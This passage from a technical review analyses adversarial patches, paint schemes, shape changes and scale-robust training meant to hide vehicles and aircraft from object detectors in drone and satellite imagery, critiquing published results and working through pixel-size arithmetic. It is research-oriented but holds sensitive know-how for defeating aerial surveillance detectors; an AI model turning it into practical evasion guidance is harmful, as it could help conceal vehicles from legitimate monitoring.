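Such a pattern works without covering any part of the car because a single-pass detector's score for a box also depends on the surroundings. The detector relies on them because they helped to predict where vehicles were in the training images. *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) describes a detector that responded mainly to the road in front of vehicles and not to the vehicles themselves. When the background changed, it missed most of the vehicles it had found before. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* uses this dependence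 to stop a YOLO detector from detecting a whole class, with a pattern that touches no object of that class. Training the detector to rely less on context made it harder to fool.

In the Dutch study, the pattern beside the aircraft was by far the weakest of the three in the table. A 2022 benchmark by Lian and colleagues suggests that this was partly due to the detector. They computed patterns for ten detectors and tested each pattern on the detector it was made for. Against YOLOv2, the model that the Dutch team used, a pattern on the aircraft was again stronger, lowering average precision to 6.3%, compared with 20.7% for one beside it. But the pattern beside the aircraft was stronger against seven of the ten detectors, including all five versions of YOLOv5. On YOLOv5n, it lowered average precision to 39.4%, while the pattern on the aircraft left it at 83.9%.

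Patterns placed beside an aircraft need a noise control, because even a random panel changes the context. Lian and colleagues ran one only for patterns on the aircraft, reasoning that a panel beside it covers nothing. In Du and colleagues' digital test, however, random strips around a car lowered its objectness score by 22%. Noise beside the aircraft had almost no effect in the Dutch study, so the error from omitting the control probably depends on the detector and the layout.

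In *CBA*, Lian and colleagues went further and put the pattern on the ground under the aircraft. They cut the aircraft's outline out of a square and optimised only the pixels outside it. Because one outline doesn't fit every type of aircraft, they filled it with a picture of their own model aircraft, pasted the square beside the real aircraft in the training images, and lowered the detector's scores for both.

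They then printed the backgrounds, placed 18 aircraft models at a scale of 1:400 on them and photographed the result. Ten of twenty detectors detected no aircraft with a confidence above 0.2 on the background computed for them. Among the other ten, the highest average confidence was 0.44. For the detector Cascade R-CNN, the average was zero with the background pattern and 0.91 with a smaller pattern on top of each aircraft. Size alone does not seem to explain the difference, because a pattern from their earlier method hardly affected the detector at the same size and position as the background. They did not report a test with a plain sheet. At full scale, an aircraft 30 metres long and 30 metres wide would need a printed surface of roughly 900 square metres, and the pattern would protect it only while it was parked there.

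Patterns around a vehicle also depend more on positioning. Woo and Lee point out that a roof panel moves with the car, whereas a car can stop in the wrong place between strips on the ground. If it stops half a metre to one side, each strip is out of position by two and a half times its own width. Even a pattern on the target has to be in the right place. In Thys and colleagues' images, the people whom the detector still found were mostly those with an off-centre pattern, because the loop had only pasted it in the middle. Du and colleagues tried to allow for such errors by varying the size and angle of their patterns during optimisation. Their strips still did worse than the roof panel outdoors, although they had done better in digital tests.

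## Painting the whole vehicle or changing its shape

Paint covering a whole vehicle looks different from different camera positions, whereas a flat panel on the roof looks much the same from most positions above it. A camera in front sees the bonnet and windscreen, a camera overhead sees mainly the roof, and each curve distorts the pattern differently. Pasting the pattern into photographs therefore no longer works, and the designer needs a three-dimensional model of the vehicle.

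### Optimising through a renderer

The model consists of a mesh, which is a net of small triangles that gives the vehicle its shape, and a texture, a flat picture that software wraps around the mesh like a skin. The pattern is the texture. A renderer draws the painted vehicle as a camera would see it from a chosen position, and the software places the drawing in a background image. The formula for pasting a panel needs only one new part:

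x* = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ R(V, P, φ),

where R is the renderer, V the mesh, P the pattern and φ the camera position, and M is now 1 inside the vehicle's outline. The renderer must be differentiable, which means that the software can trace each pixel of the picture back to the points of paint that coloured it. It can then calculate the loss as it would for a panel, and correct the paint.

*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes two difficulties with using pictures of a car to optimise its paint. A distant car covers few pixels, so each picture corrects only scattered points of paint and leaves the points between them unchanged. Corrections from different views can also conflict. If the correction from the front view lightens a spot on the bonnet and the one from above darkens it, they cancel out.

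Their method copies each correction to neighbouring points that the picture missed. It then takes the views in order, starting with the one in which the car is hardest to hide, and removes from each correction whatever repeats or opposes the earlier ones. In a driving simulator, plain optimisation left the detector YOLOv3 with an average precision of 11.8%, and the two additions lowered this to 2.2%. Copying alone lowered it to 3.5%. (Similar rendering can produce clothing meant to fool drones, as in *VFACamou* (2026).)

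### The effect of the viewing angle

The same study compared its paint scheme with five earlier ones on a simulated Audi. The camera circled the car at several elevation angles, where 0° is level with the car and 90° would be directly overhead.

| Paint scheme | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpainted | 97.6 | 98.2 | 96.2 | 85.4 | 45.3 |
| DAS | 93.4 | 93.4 | 95.6 | 73.5 | 45.3 |
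| FCA | 93.4 | 65.8 | 39.8 | 10.5 | 3.3 |
| DTA | 76.8 | 72.4 | 56.9 | 22.1 | 0.6 |
| ACTIVE | 65.2 | 32.6 | 19.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RAUCA | 38.7 | 9.9 | 13.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Gradient calibration | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

*Average precision of YOLOv3 in percent, by elevation angle, from Liang and colleagues' gradient-calibration study. A stronger paint scheme has a lower figure.*

In the 60° column, which is the closest to an overhead view, five of the six schemes score almost zero. But the unpainted car scores only 45.3% there, so paint could lower the score by at most 45.3 percentage points. Liang and colleagues attribute the success at steep angles to the tyres and other unpainted features being out of view. But those features are also out of view on the unpainted car, and YOLOv3 was trained on COCO, whose everyday photographs were taken mostly at ground level.

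The 45° column is better evidence because the detector still recognises the unpainted car well there, at 85.4%, and three schemes reduce that score to below 2%. The study did not test a plain or random coat of paint as a control, but the weakest scheme, DAS, shows that an unusual paint job does not always defeat the detector. With DAS, the detector still scores 73.5% at 45°, and its score at 60° is the same as for the unpainted car.

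*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports a similar trend. All the schemes it compares do relatively well as the camera approaches 50°, which again suggests that the angle partly explains their success. The term "bird's-eye view" in a title doesn't necessarily mean that the study is about overhead imagery. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026), for example, the cameras are on a car, and software combines their pictures into a map.

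### Gaussian splatting and relighting

A simulator offers a limited choice of vehicles, and its light and surfaces look artificial. Gaussian splatting instead builds the model from photographs of a real object. It replaces the mesh with many soft, partly transparent ellipsoids ("splats") and adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until the rendered pictures match the photographs. The result looks realistic and renders quickly, which helps because the optimisation needs thousands of pictures.

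An ordinary splat can change colour with the viewing direction, to imitate reflections. When optimising camouflage, the software may therefore make the same spot green for a camera in front and grey for one overhead, which ordinary paint can't reproduce. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stores the colour of the surface separately from the light that falls on it and optimises only the surface colour. It can then relight the vehicle for noon, dusk or fog without changing the paint. It also spends more of its optimisation rounds on the views and lighting in which the detector still finds the car.

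In simulation, their paint reduced the average precision of six detectors to 6.8%, or to 12.6% without the separation of colour and light. The unpainted car scored only 61.3%, averaged over angles from level to directly overhead. Two larger models, DINO and GLIP, scored 89.9% and 93.9% on the same car unpainted, and 74.2% and 67.5% on it painted. The painted car was evidently still recognisable in the pictures, so the near-zero scores depend heavily on the choice of detectors.

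Lou and colleagues' physical test has a better baseline. They put printed stickers on a 1:24 model car and photographed it at 30° and 60°, from distances equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres at full size. YOLOv3's average precision was 91.3% on the bare model and 28.4% on the covered one, so the stickers had a large effect on a detector that worked well without them.

Lou and colleagues report a 6.1-point lead over the best competitor, but their results show a different scheme, ACTIVE, in second place, 4.4 points behind. In the same test, the gradient-calibration scheme did much worse than in its inventors' simulation, with its score rising from 2.2% to 56.2% on the model car and 81.5% in low light. Rivalry is unlikely to explain the difference, since the two studies share three authors. The scheme may have been at a disadvantage, though, because the model car was a different Audi from the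 simulated one. Even so, the gap is a good reason to be cautious about simulated scores.

### A car that looks like grass only from above

*ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) exploits the colour changes that R-PGA removes. The attacker downloads a splat model of a scene, renders about 25 views of a car from above and uses an image generator to turn the car into grass or road in those views. The attacker then refits the splats to the edited images, and the car still looks normal from the ground.

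Hull and colleagues mention hiding from overhead surveillance as an example, but they limit the attack to digital scenes and leave printed objects to future work. The attack threatens people who train or test detectors on downloaded scenes. It has little relevance to someone painting a real truck.

| Camera height above the car | Unaltered car | Car altered to look like grass |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 0.22 | 0.03 |
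| 16 m | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 20 m | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 24 m | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 30 m | 0.37 | 0.16 |

*Average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over six detectors, from Hull and colleagues.*

The detectors were poor at finding the unaltered car from any of these heights. At 20 metres, where they did best, the alteration removed the smallest share of their average precision, 55%. Individual detectors showed the same pattern. YOLOv8 found the unaltered car in only 50 views and lost it in 49 of them after the alteration, whereas YOLOv3 found it in 126 views and lost it in 54. The pooled success rate of 65% therefore depends as much on the detectors as on the alteration.

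### Texture against shape

Detectors trained on views from above give a fairer test for overhead imagery. In *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) trained three such detectors on rendered cars seen from within 20° of the vertical, with a ground sample distance of 12.5 cm. They then computed a single paint scheme to suit many cars. In other experiments they changed the bodywork, either alone or together with the paint.

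They also asked what a workshop could actually produce. A full-colour vinyl wrap costs $2,000 or more and needs trained fitters, so they tried three restrictions on the paint:

- Square blocks of about 15 cm, which someone could apply as stickers or paint by hand.
- No paint on the windows and certain other parts, so that the vehicle can still be driven.
- A small number of colours. In the strictest version, the software had to use five colours taken from the background images and could choose only where to put them.

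(*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) also uses a fixed palette, to bring adversarial patterns closer to ordinary camouflage, but does not validate them physically.)

The software could change the car's shape by pushing its surface outwards, as long as the two sides stayed symmetrical. The researchers then chose the deformation size that best balanced success against practicality. They tested everything in the simple renderer used for the optimisation and in Blender, which is more realistic.

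| Change to the car | Simple renderer | Blender |
|---|---|---|
| Paint, no restrictions | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| Paint in 15 cm blocks | 94.8% | 63.8% |
| Paint with windows left clear | 75.8% | 44.4% |
| Paint in blocks, five fixed colours, windows left clear | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| Random blocks in five fixed colours | 3.2% | 20.2% |
| Shape only | 89.8% | 78.9% |
| Shape and paint in blocks, five fixed colours | 89.3% | 77.9% |

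*Share of detected cars that the change hid, minus any cars that the detectors found only after the change, averaged over three detectors. From Yeghiazaryan and colleagues.*

Painting in blocks lowers the attack's success only a little, probably because a 15 cm block is just slightly wider than one pixel, so the image would blur any finer detail. Leaving the windows clear lowers it far more, from 70.0% to 44.4% for unrestricted paint in Blender.

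With the windows covered in both cases, computed blocks in five colours lowered average precision in Blender by 49 points, while random blocks, which serve as a control, lowered it by 18. The optimisation therefore adds considerably to the effect, even with so few colours.

Shape changes alone were 9 points more effective than paint in Blender, but unrestricted paint was 6 points more effective in the simple renderer. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues conclude that shape changes alone are less effective than paint. The Blender result deserves more weight, though, because Blender's pictures look more like photographs and the software had not optimised anything on them. On this evidence shape mattered more, perhaps because a changed outline remains more effective than a pattern when the renderer changes.

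However, the shape change is drastic, with the surface moving by up to 40% of the car's width, or 72 cm on a car 1.8 metres wide. Adding paint in blocks halves that limit and hides almost as many cars. The study compares the computed shapes with the original car but not with an arbitrary bulge of the same size, so a crude frame of boards and canvas might work as well.

All the success rates in the table are for detectors trained on rendered pictures. These detectors reached an average precision of only 49% to 64% on real aerial photographs, compared with 80% to 96% for detectors trained on real photographs. All three also performed worse in Blender than in the simple renderer, though YOLOv5 only slightly. This may explain part of the odd rise in the success rate of the most restricted paint scheme, from 12.7% to 44.6%, since the rate for random blocks also rose.

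### Camouflage as image editing

Without restrictions, the paint schemes in that study had garish, saturated colours. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tries to combine an adversarial pattern with traditional blending by having an image generator repaint the vehicle in a real photograph.

The training has two stages. In the first, the generator learns to make the vehicle look like a reference area while keeping the vehicle's original pattern of light and dark, so that it still has the shape of a car. The second stage adds a loss that rewards the generator when the detector classifies the vehicle as background. The reference area can be the ground around the vehicle, but the paint then suits only that spot. It can also be something typical of the type of scene, such as a house in a residential area or a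 tree in a car park. The vehicle could then move around within that type of scene without new paint.

The tests used 728 aerial photographs from New Zealand, also at 12.5 cm per pixel. The detector Faster R-CNN scored 98.3% on the unaltered cars, and another detector, ViTDet, scored 97.8%. Their scores fell to 18.3% and 13.7% on cars edited to match the ground around them, and to 27.5% and 11.1% on cars edited to match a typical object.

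The researchers also ran the first stage alone, which blends the car into its surroundings without an adversarial pattern. This left Faster R-CNN at 77% or 92% and ViTDet at 53% or 85%, depending on the reference area. Most of the effect therefore comes from the adversarial stage, and matching colours alone does little against a detector trained on overhead images of cars.

It is unknown whether the edited cars would also escape a human analyst. Fang and colleagues asked people which of three edited versions best matched the reference area, but did not ask them to find a car in an unmarked image. Their method was clearly preferred when the reference was a typical object. When the reference was the surrounding ground, it did only about as well as a rival method on the aerial photographs.

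The digital camouflage also has an advantage that paint would lack, because the generator fitted each car's pattern to one photograph, taken from one angle in one kind of light. The method has no three-dimensional model of the car and does not account for other viewpoints. The researchers also enlarged each photograph from 112 to 512 pixels across, so a pixel of the edited picture covers less than 3 cm of ground. If the detector received the pictures at that size, it may have responded to details too small for a camera with a ground sample distance of 12.5 cm to record.

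For a physical test, Fang and colleagues fixed an 18 cm 3D-printed car to a whiteboard, projected nine of the edited aerial photographs onto it in a nearly dark room, and took pictures with a phone. They report a success rate of 100%, but at a confidence threshold of 0.948, which they chose because it gave the best F1 score on ordinary images. The four cars matched to their surroundings all scored below 0.22 and would stay hidden at most thresholds. The five matched to a typical object reportedly scored at most 0.55, so a user with a threshold of 0.5 might still detect some of them. The phone stood close to the projector and photographed each car from the angle for which the generator had designed the pattern. The colours survived projection and a second photograph, but the test did not include paint, daylight or other viewpoints.

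## Working out how much of a pattern reaches the sensor

A detector can respond only to the parts of a pattern that the camera records. How much the camera records depends mainly on the ground sample distance, which can be calculated from three numbers. This calculation can rule out some claims about camouflage without an experiment.

### From flying height to pixel size

Picture one pixel on the sensor and the strip of ground it covers. Lines drawn from the edges of each through the lens form two similar triangles, one as tall as the focal length f and the other as tall as the altitude H. If p is the pixel pitch, meaning the distance between the centres of neighbouring sensor pixels, and g is the ground sample distance, then g/H = p/f, so

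g = p · H / f.

Shrestha and colleagues' simulated drone camera has a pixel pitch of 4.82 micrometres and a focal length of 3.43 millimetres, much like the camera of a DJI Phantom 4. From 40 metres up, g is 0.00000482 × 40 / 0.00343, or 5.6 cm, and doubling the height doubles g. In *An Exploratory Study on Imaging Resolution, Operational Parameters, and Measurement Uncertainty*, Lee, Lee and Kim (2026) found the expected relationship on real flights, at five distances between 6 and 52 metres from a concrete wall.

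If the maker does not state the pixel pitch, dividing the sensor's width by the number of pixels across it gives the pitch. *A Multi-Disciplinary Approach to Remote Sensing through Low-Cost UAVs* uses a 3.6 mm lens and a sensor 6.25 mm wide with 4,000 pixels across, so each pixel covers 2.6 cm of ground from 60 metres. That is less than half the simulated camera's figure, from a greater height, so height alone is a poor guide to detail.

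### Two metres of roof

Suppose a truck carries a square panel 2 metres wide. At 5.6 cm per pixel, the panel is about 36 pixels wide and covers nearly 1,300 pixels. In a satellite image at 30 cm per pixel, it is about 6.7 pixels wide and covers about 44 pixels.

A camera needs at least two pixels to record one cycle of a striped pattern, one for the light stripe and one for the dark. This is known as the Nyquist limit. At 30 cm per pixel, the shortest cycle the camera can record is 0.6 metres long, so only about three cycles fit across the roof. In the drone image, about 18 fit.

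Three cycles is the best case, because it requires the stripes to line up with the pixels, which nobody on the ground can control. If the truck stops 15 cm further along, every pixel covers half a light stripe and half a dark one, and the whole panel looks grey in the image. A stripe must be two pixels wide, or 60 cm, to be certain of filling at least one whole pixel, and three single stripes of that width take up almost the whole roof.

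### Why fine patterns turn grey

A pixel has one value for each colour, which is the average of the light from the area it covers. On a chequerboard of red and green squares 1 cm wide, a pixel 5.6 cm wide covers about 31 squares, so it and its neighbours all record a dull yellow. If the pattern relied on the contrast between red and green, that contrast is missing from the image. The same mixing happens when a camera moves away from a pattern and when software shrinks an image, as *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* explains. Large areas of one colour survive because most of the pixels inside them cover only that colour.

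Stripes that are slightly too fine for the sensor can also appear in the image as wider, false stripes. If the cycle is 40 cm long and the pixels are 30 cm wide, the brightness repeats every four pixels, so the image shows a cycle of 1.2 metres. Averaging within each pixel would leave these stripes with about 30% of the original contrast. The detector then receives a different pattern from the one designed, and the false stripes shift position on the roof whenever the camera moves.

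In the same study of clusters, which attacked a person detector, patches with fewer than about 1,000 separate areas of colour had little effect, and adding more areas beyond 1,000 brought no further gain. A 2-metre panel with 44 pixels in the satellite image has far too few pixels to show that many areas. Patterns on vehicles seen from above may need fewer. The painted cars that Yeghiazaryan and colleagues rendered at 12.5 cm per pixel had blocks 15 cm wide, and most of them escaped detection. About 360 such blocks fit on the top of a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, about eight times the number of pixels on the panel.

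### Pattern cells per image pixel

Designers usually store a pattern as a grid of small coloured cells. Shrestha and colleagues calculate how many of these cells fall within the width of one image pixel:

ρ = R · g / s,

where R is the number of cells across the pattern and s is its width on the vehicle. Each cell is s/R wide, so the formula simply divides the width of a pixel on the ground by the width of a cell. Their decals have R = 256 and s = 2.0 m, which makes a cell 7.8 mm wide. With g = 0.056 m, ρ is 7.17, and one pixel averages about 51 cells.

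For a satellite image at 30 cm per pixel, ρ is 256 × 0.30 / 2.0 = 38.4, so one pixel averages nearly 1,500 cells and the satellite reduces the pattern's 65,536 cells to about 44 averages. Printing the pattern more finely does not help, because a larger R raises ρ but does not change s/g, the number of pixels across the panel. Only a bigger panel or a closer camera can raise that number.

| Image | Ground sample distance | Pixels across the panel | Light-dark cycles, at most | Cells per pixel (ρ) |
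|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone camera at 40 m | 5.6 cm | 36 | 18 | 7.2 |
| Aerial photograph | 12.5 cm | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Simulated drone camera at 120 m | 16.9 cm | 12 | 6 | 21.6 |
| Satellite, black and white | 30 cm | 7 | 3 | 38.4 |
| Satellite, colour | 1.24 m | 1.6 | 0.8 | 159 |

*Calculated for a panel 2 metres wide with 256 cells across, seen from directly above.*

Shrestha and colleagues use ρ to blur the pattern during optimisation, so that its effect cannot depend on detail the camera would lose. Even so, their decal's success rate against a pixel-labelling model fell from 69% at the lowest heights to 18% at 30 to 40 metres and 4% at the highest. At 63 metres, the greatest height in the test, the decal was still about 23 pixels wide, enough for 11 cycles. The researchers consider the decline consistent with their formula, but a loss of fine detail is unlikely to be the whole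 explanation. The arithmetic can show that a pattern is too fine to work, but not that a coarser one will succeed.

### Colour, blur and haze

The colour row in the table comes from *System Characterization Report on the WorldView-3 Imager* (Cantrell, Christopherson and colleagues, 2021), a US Geological Survey assessment of a commercial satellite with 31 cm pixels in black and white and 1.24-metre pixels in colour. A 2-metre panel is too small for a single light-dark cycle in the colour bands. Software can combine the bands into a sharp colour picture, but its fine detail comes from the black-and-white band, so red and green areas of equal brightness in that band would largely merge.

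The lens adds blur by spreading a point of light over more than one pixel. In WorldView-3's colour bands, the blurred point is 1.2 to 1.7 pixels wide, measured at half its peak brightness. At the two-pixel limit, averaging within each pixel would by itself leave 64% of a pattern's contrast, but the whole system leaves only 9% to 19%. If a pattern at this limit varies between 80% and 20% brightness on the ground, a difference of 60 points, the image shows a difference of 6 to 11 points.

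These are respectable figures for a satellite. Lin (2025) presented a grading scale on which 7% to 13% is "good" and 13% to 25% is "excellent". The newer Pléiades Neo satellites keep 22% to 34% in their colour bands, according to the *System Characterization Report on the Pléiades Neo Imager* (Cantrell, Sampath and colleagues, 2023). All these measurements are for colour, so the black-and-white bands may differ.

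Smaller pixels do not guarantee a sharper picture. Lin compared two generations of another commercial satellite system. The older had 1-metre pixels and a blur 1.4 metres wide, while the newer had 0.7-metre pixels and a blur 2.0 metres wide. Anyone who judged the newer one by its pixel size alone would greatly overestimate how much of a roof pattern it could record.

Woo and Lee point out that aerial and satellite cameras also look through a long stretch of air. Haze scatters away some of the light from the ground and adds stray light, which lowers the contrast of both coarse and fine patterns. If 70% of the light gets through, the 6 to 11 points in the example above become 4 to 8. Software can stretch the contrast, but this also amplifies the camera's noise.

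Tests on toy vehicles mostly avoid haze because the camera is close. A 1:24 scale model photographed from 1/24 of the distance covers as many pixels as the real vehicle would. Shrestha and colleagues rely on this equivalence, but they warn that it doesn't extend to atmospheric effects, surface finish or the movement of the aircraft.

### Tilted views

These figures assume the camera looks straight down. If it flies at the same height but views the panel at an angle θ from the vertical, the distance grows by a factor of 1/cos θ, which multiplies both dimensions of the panel in the image by cos θ. Foreshortening multiplies the dimension along the line of sight by cos θ again. From 40 metres up, the panel that measured 36 by 36 pixels measures about 25 by 18 at 45° and 18 by 9 at 60°.

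The ground sample distance also varies within a tilted image, because the far side of the scene is further from the camera. For this reason, *Multi-Camera Imaging System for UAV Photogrammetry* gives no single value for its tilted cameras. A claim that a pattern works "at 10 cm per pixel" is therefore incomplete without the viewing angle.

Shrestha and colleagues' decal defeated the same pixel-labelling model in 29% of cases within 10° of the vertical, 7% between 30° and 40°, and none beyond 60°. An ordinary decal of the same size did almost nothing at any angle, so the effect that declined with angle came from the computed pattern. Lost pixels probably explain only part of the decline, because the researchers had optimised the decal on views within 8° of the vertical.

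### Compression and resizing

Drones usually compress their video before sending it. Common formats store a brightness value for each pixel but only one colour value for every block of two by two pixels. At 5.6 cm per pixel, the colour detail is no finer than about 11 cm. Stronger compression also discards faint, fine variations in brightness, which may be all that remains of a pattern after blur and haze.

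The detection software may then shrink the image, as Woo and Lee do when they reduce theirs to 256 by 256 pixels. Shrinking the 1280-pixel-wide frames from Shrestha and colleagues' simulated drone to that size would increase the width of ground each pixel covers from 5.6 to 28 cm. The drone's picture would then contain hardly more detail than a satellite's, and one of Woo and Lee's 20 cm ground strips would be less than a pixel wide. Cutting a large image into tiles at full resolution, as Adhikari and colleagues did, avoids this loss.

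Enlarging an image, as Fang and colleagues did, does not restore lost detail, so the relevant ground sample distance is the coarsest one at any stage between the camera and the detector.

### A 48-metre patch printed at 1.2 metres

A pattern pasted into an existing image skips most of this chain, so it keeps all its contrast while the lens and the air have blurred the vehicle around it. Woo and Lee partly avoid this by applying simulated weather after pasting. Pasting also makes it easy to lose track of the pattern's real width, which is its width in pixels multiplied by the ground sample distance.

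In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) computed a patch 160 pixels wide on satellite images with a ground sample distance of 30 cm. On the ground, the patch would measure 160 × 0.3 = 48 metres on each side. They printed it on paper 4 feet (1.2 metres) wide, about 40 times too narrow.

In the satellite images used for training, this print would be 4 pixels wide. To make it 160 pixels wide again, a camera needs a ground sample distance of 7.6 mm, which the drone camera in the earlier example would reach at a height of about 5 metres. Hartnett and colleagues filmed mostly from 400 feet (122 metres). From that height, the example camera would record the print about 7 pixels wide, though their camera may have been sharper.

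Physical size also affects how to interpret their digital results. On aerial images at 15 cm per pixel, another 160-pixel patch lowered a detector's mean average precision from 0.45 to 0.19, while a random patch lowered it only to 0.40. The optimisation had an effect, but the patch would be 24 metres wide on the ground and cover more than two tennis courts.

The printed patches failed outdoors, and Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale was the main reason. To test this, they digitally resized the 30 cm patch and the image separately. In the example they show, shrinking either one to 89.5% of its size canceled the patch's effect, even with the least damaging of the several resizing methods they tried.

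A 160-pixel patch reduced by that amount is still 143 pixels wide, so it keeps most of its detail. The patch seems to have depended on its exact size relative to the objects in the image, which is a different weakness from having too few pixels. Because of the resizing result, the researchers varied the patch's size at random between half and double during optimisation, but they saw no noticeable improvement.

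## Training a pattern over a continuous range of scales

When a drone climbs from 50 to 500 metres, a roof panel shrinks to a tenth of its former width in the image. In the resizing test by Hartnett and colleagues, shrinking a patch by about 10% was enough to cancel its effect. A pattern meant for a moving camera has to work across much larger changes. The obvious remedy is to vary its size during optimisation, but it is much less clear how wide a range of sizes one pattern can cover.

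### Averaging the loss over scale

Let s be the number of image pixels per metre of ground. It is the inverse of the ground sample distance, so it halves when the camera's height doubles. Let L(P, s) be the loss for pattern P at that scale, averaged over the training images and over random changes of angle and light. Continuous-scale training looks for the pattern that minimises

J(P) = ∫ p(s) · L(P, s) ds,

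where the integral runs from the smallest scale to the largest and p(s) sets how often each scale comes up. This is expectation over transformation with scale as one of the random changes. The software never works out the integral. It draws a new s for each round, shows the detector the pattern at that size and corrects the pattern slightly, and the corrections average out over thousands of rounds.

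Training at one size minimises only L(P, s₀), so the loss does not penalise failure at other sizes. When Adhikari and colleagues shrank their large aircraft pattern, for instance, it was much less effective than one computed at the smaller size.

With a few fixed sizes, the loss is the plain average of L(P, s₁), L(P, s₂) and so on. *VFACamou* used this method to train clothing designed to hide people from drones, at 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 times the person's original height in the image. Each size is 11% to 14% smaller than the next one up. A pattern as sensitive to scale as Hartnett's could work at all four sizes and still lose some of its effect in between. Covering a tenfold range in similar steps would take about 18 sizes, and drawing from the whole range is simpler than using that many. None of the studies discussed here compares a handful of sizes with a continuous range on the same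 detector, so the advantage of the latter is still a guess.

### Why paint cannot rescale itself

Another approach is to resize the pattern for each target. In their 2022 benchmark, Lian and colleagues measured the box around each aircraft and gave the pattern a width of

w = √(r · w_t · h_t),

where w_t and h_t are the width and height of the box and r is the share of its area that the pattern should cover. Mei and colleagues describe a similar method, Patch-Noobj, which adapts the patch's width and height to the size of the aircraft. The reason for such rescaling, as Shrestha and colleagues summarise it, is that a patch small enough not to cover a small aircraft is too small to affect a large one.

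A real panel partly matches the formula. When a drone climbs straight up, the vehicle and the panel shrink together in the image, so the panel still covers the same share of the vehicle. But the panel's width in metres is fixed, whereas the formula can change the width from one image to the next. Matching the formula on a mixed fleet would require a different panel size for each type of vehicle.

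Even then, the match would fail when the drone turned, because the formula uses boxes whose sides are parallel to the edges of the image. A truck 7.5 metres long and 2.5 metres wide has a box of about 19 square metres when it lines up with the image. If the drone turns by 45°, the box becomes a square 7.1 metres wide with an area of 50 square metres. The formula then makes the pattern 63% wider, although the paint on the roof stays the same size.

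In a more extreme case, Hartnett and colleagues digitally pasted a 160-pixel patch, computed on satellite images, into pictures from a satellite, an aircraft and a low-flying drone. It caused false detections in all three, and also suppressed real ones in the satellite picture and some of the drone pictures. The patch kept its width in pixels, so on the ground it was half as wide in the aircraft picture as in the satellite picture, and narrower still in the drone pictures. A painted panel would have to become ten times as wide to keep its width in pixels as the drone climbed from 50 to 500 metres, so these examples don't show that a panel of fixed size works at very different resolutions.

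Results for rescaled patterns describe a panel that always fits its target. Lian and colleagues compared different detectors, pattern positions and resolutions, but they never switched the rescaling off, so how much it contributes is unknown. They also photographed model aircraft from several distances and angles and reported a strong effect on most of them, but they illustrated this only with pictures and gave no success rate for each distance.

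### How often each height comes up

Training depends on the distribution p(s) as well as the range of scales, because p(s) sets how often the pattern is trained at each scale. Suppose the designer expects cameras between 50 and 500 metres up. If the software draws altitudes uniformly from that range, only about 11% of the training rounds will use altitudes below 100 metres, since these make up 50 of the 450 metres.

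Log-uniform sampling instead gives each doubling of the height an equal share. Its density is

p(H) = 1 / (H · ln(H_max / H_min)),

and the share below 100 metres is ln(100/50) / ln(500/50), or 30%. The stretches from 100 to 200 metres and from 200 to 400 metres also get 30% each, which leaves 10% for the last hundred metres. The software could also draw the panel's apparent size uniformly, and since that size is proportional to 1/H, most of the rounds would then go to low altitudes.

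| What the software draws uniformly | 50–100 m | 100–250 m | 250–500 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| Logarithm of altitude | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Apparent size | 56% | 33% | 11% |

*Share of training rounds, calculated for altitudes from 50 to 500 metres.*

These shares can determine which pattern training favours. Suppose one pattern hides 90% of vehicles below 100 metres and 10% above, while another hides 40% at every height. The first averages 19% with uniform altitudes and 34% with log-uniform sampling, so training would favour the second in both cases. With uniform apparent sizes, the first averages 54% and training would favour it instead. Test results depend on the spread of heights in the same way, so a single success rate for "50 to 500 metres" means little unless the testers also report that spread or, better, give a rate for each height.

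Log-uniform sampling is a sensible default when the camera's altitude is unknown, because a change from 50 to 100 metres alters the image as much as one from 250 to 500. Uniform sampling would put more than half of the training rounds above 250 metres, where a 2-metre panel is less than 6 pixels wide in the simulated drone camera used by Shrestha and colleagues. If the detector cannot find even an unpainted vehicle from that height, those rounds barely improve the pattern.

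A pattern can score well even on a well-chosen average and still fail at a particular height. A drone that finds nothing at 300 metres may descend to 80, and if the pattern fails between 100 and 120 metres, the drone will detect the vehicle on the way down. Designers could guard against this by training the pattern for more rounds at the heights where it performs worst, as *R-PGA* does with its paint scheme for the views in which the detector still finds the car.

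### Wider ranges in tests on classifiers

The most systematic experiments on scale used image classifiers and no overhead imagery. In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020), Fendley, Lennon and colleagues trained patches to make the classifier ResNet-50 report a chosen class. They did this for 100 classes and tested each patch on 512 images, in random positions. They trained some patches at sizes from a given value up to the maximum and others at sizes from that value down to the minimum, but tested every patch over the full range.

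Patches trained at large sizes worked better at small sizes than patches trained at small sizes did at large ones. Fendley and colleagues suggest that a large patch has so many pixels that no single one matters much, so the optimisation produces broad shapes that survive shrinking. Large patches still did much better than small ones whatever the training range, and success dropped sharply once the patch was narrower than 30% of the image's edge.

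Few vehicles could carry a panel that large relative to the image. From 40 metres up, a 2-metre panel spans less than 3% of the width of Shrestha and colleagues' frames. But the 30% limit probably does not apply to detectors. The patch had to outweigh everything else in the picture and force one particular label, while a pattern on a truck only has to lower the scores of the boxes around that truck. The Dutch patterns were a fifth as wide as the aircraft's box and still hid the aircraft. Fendley and colleagues' remedy was to make patches larger but partly transparent, which helps little on a roof of fixed size.

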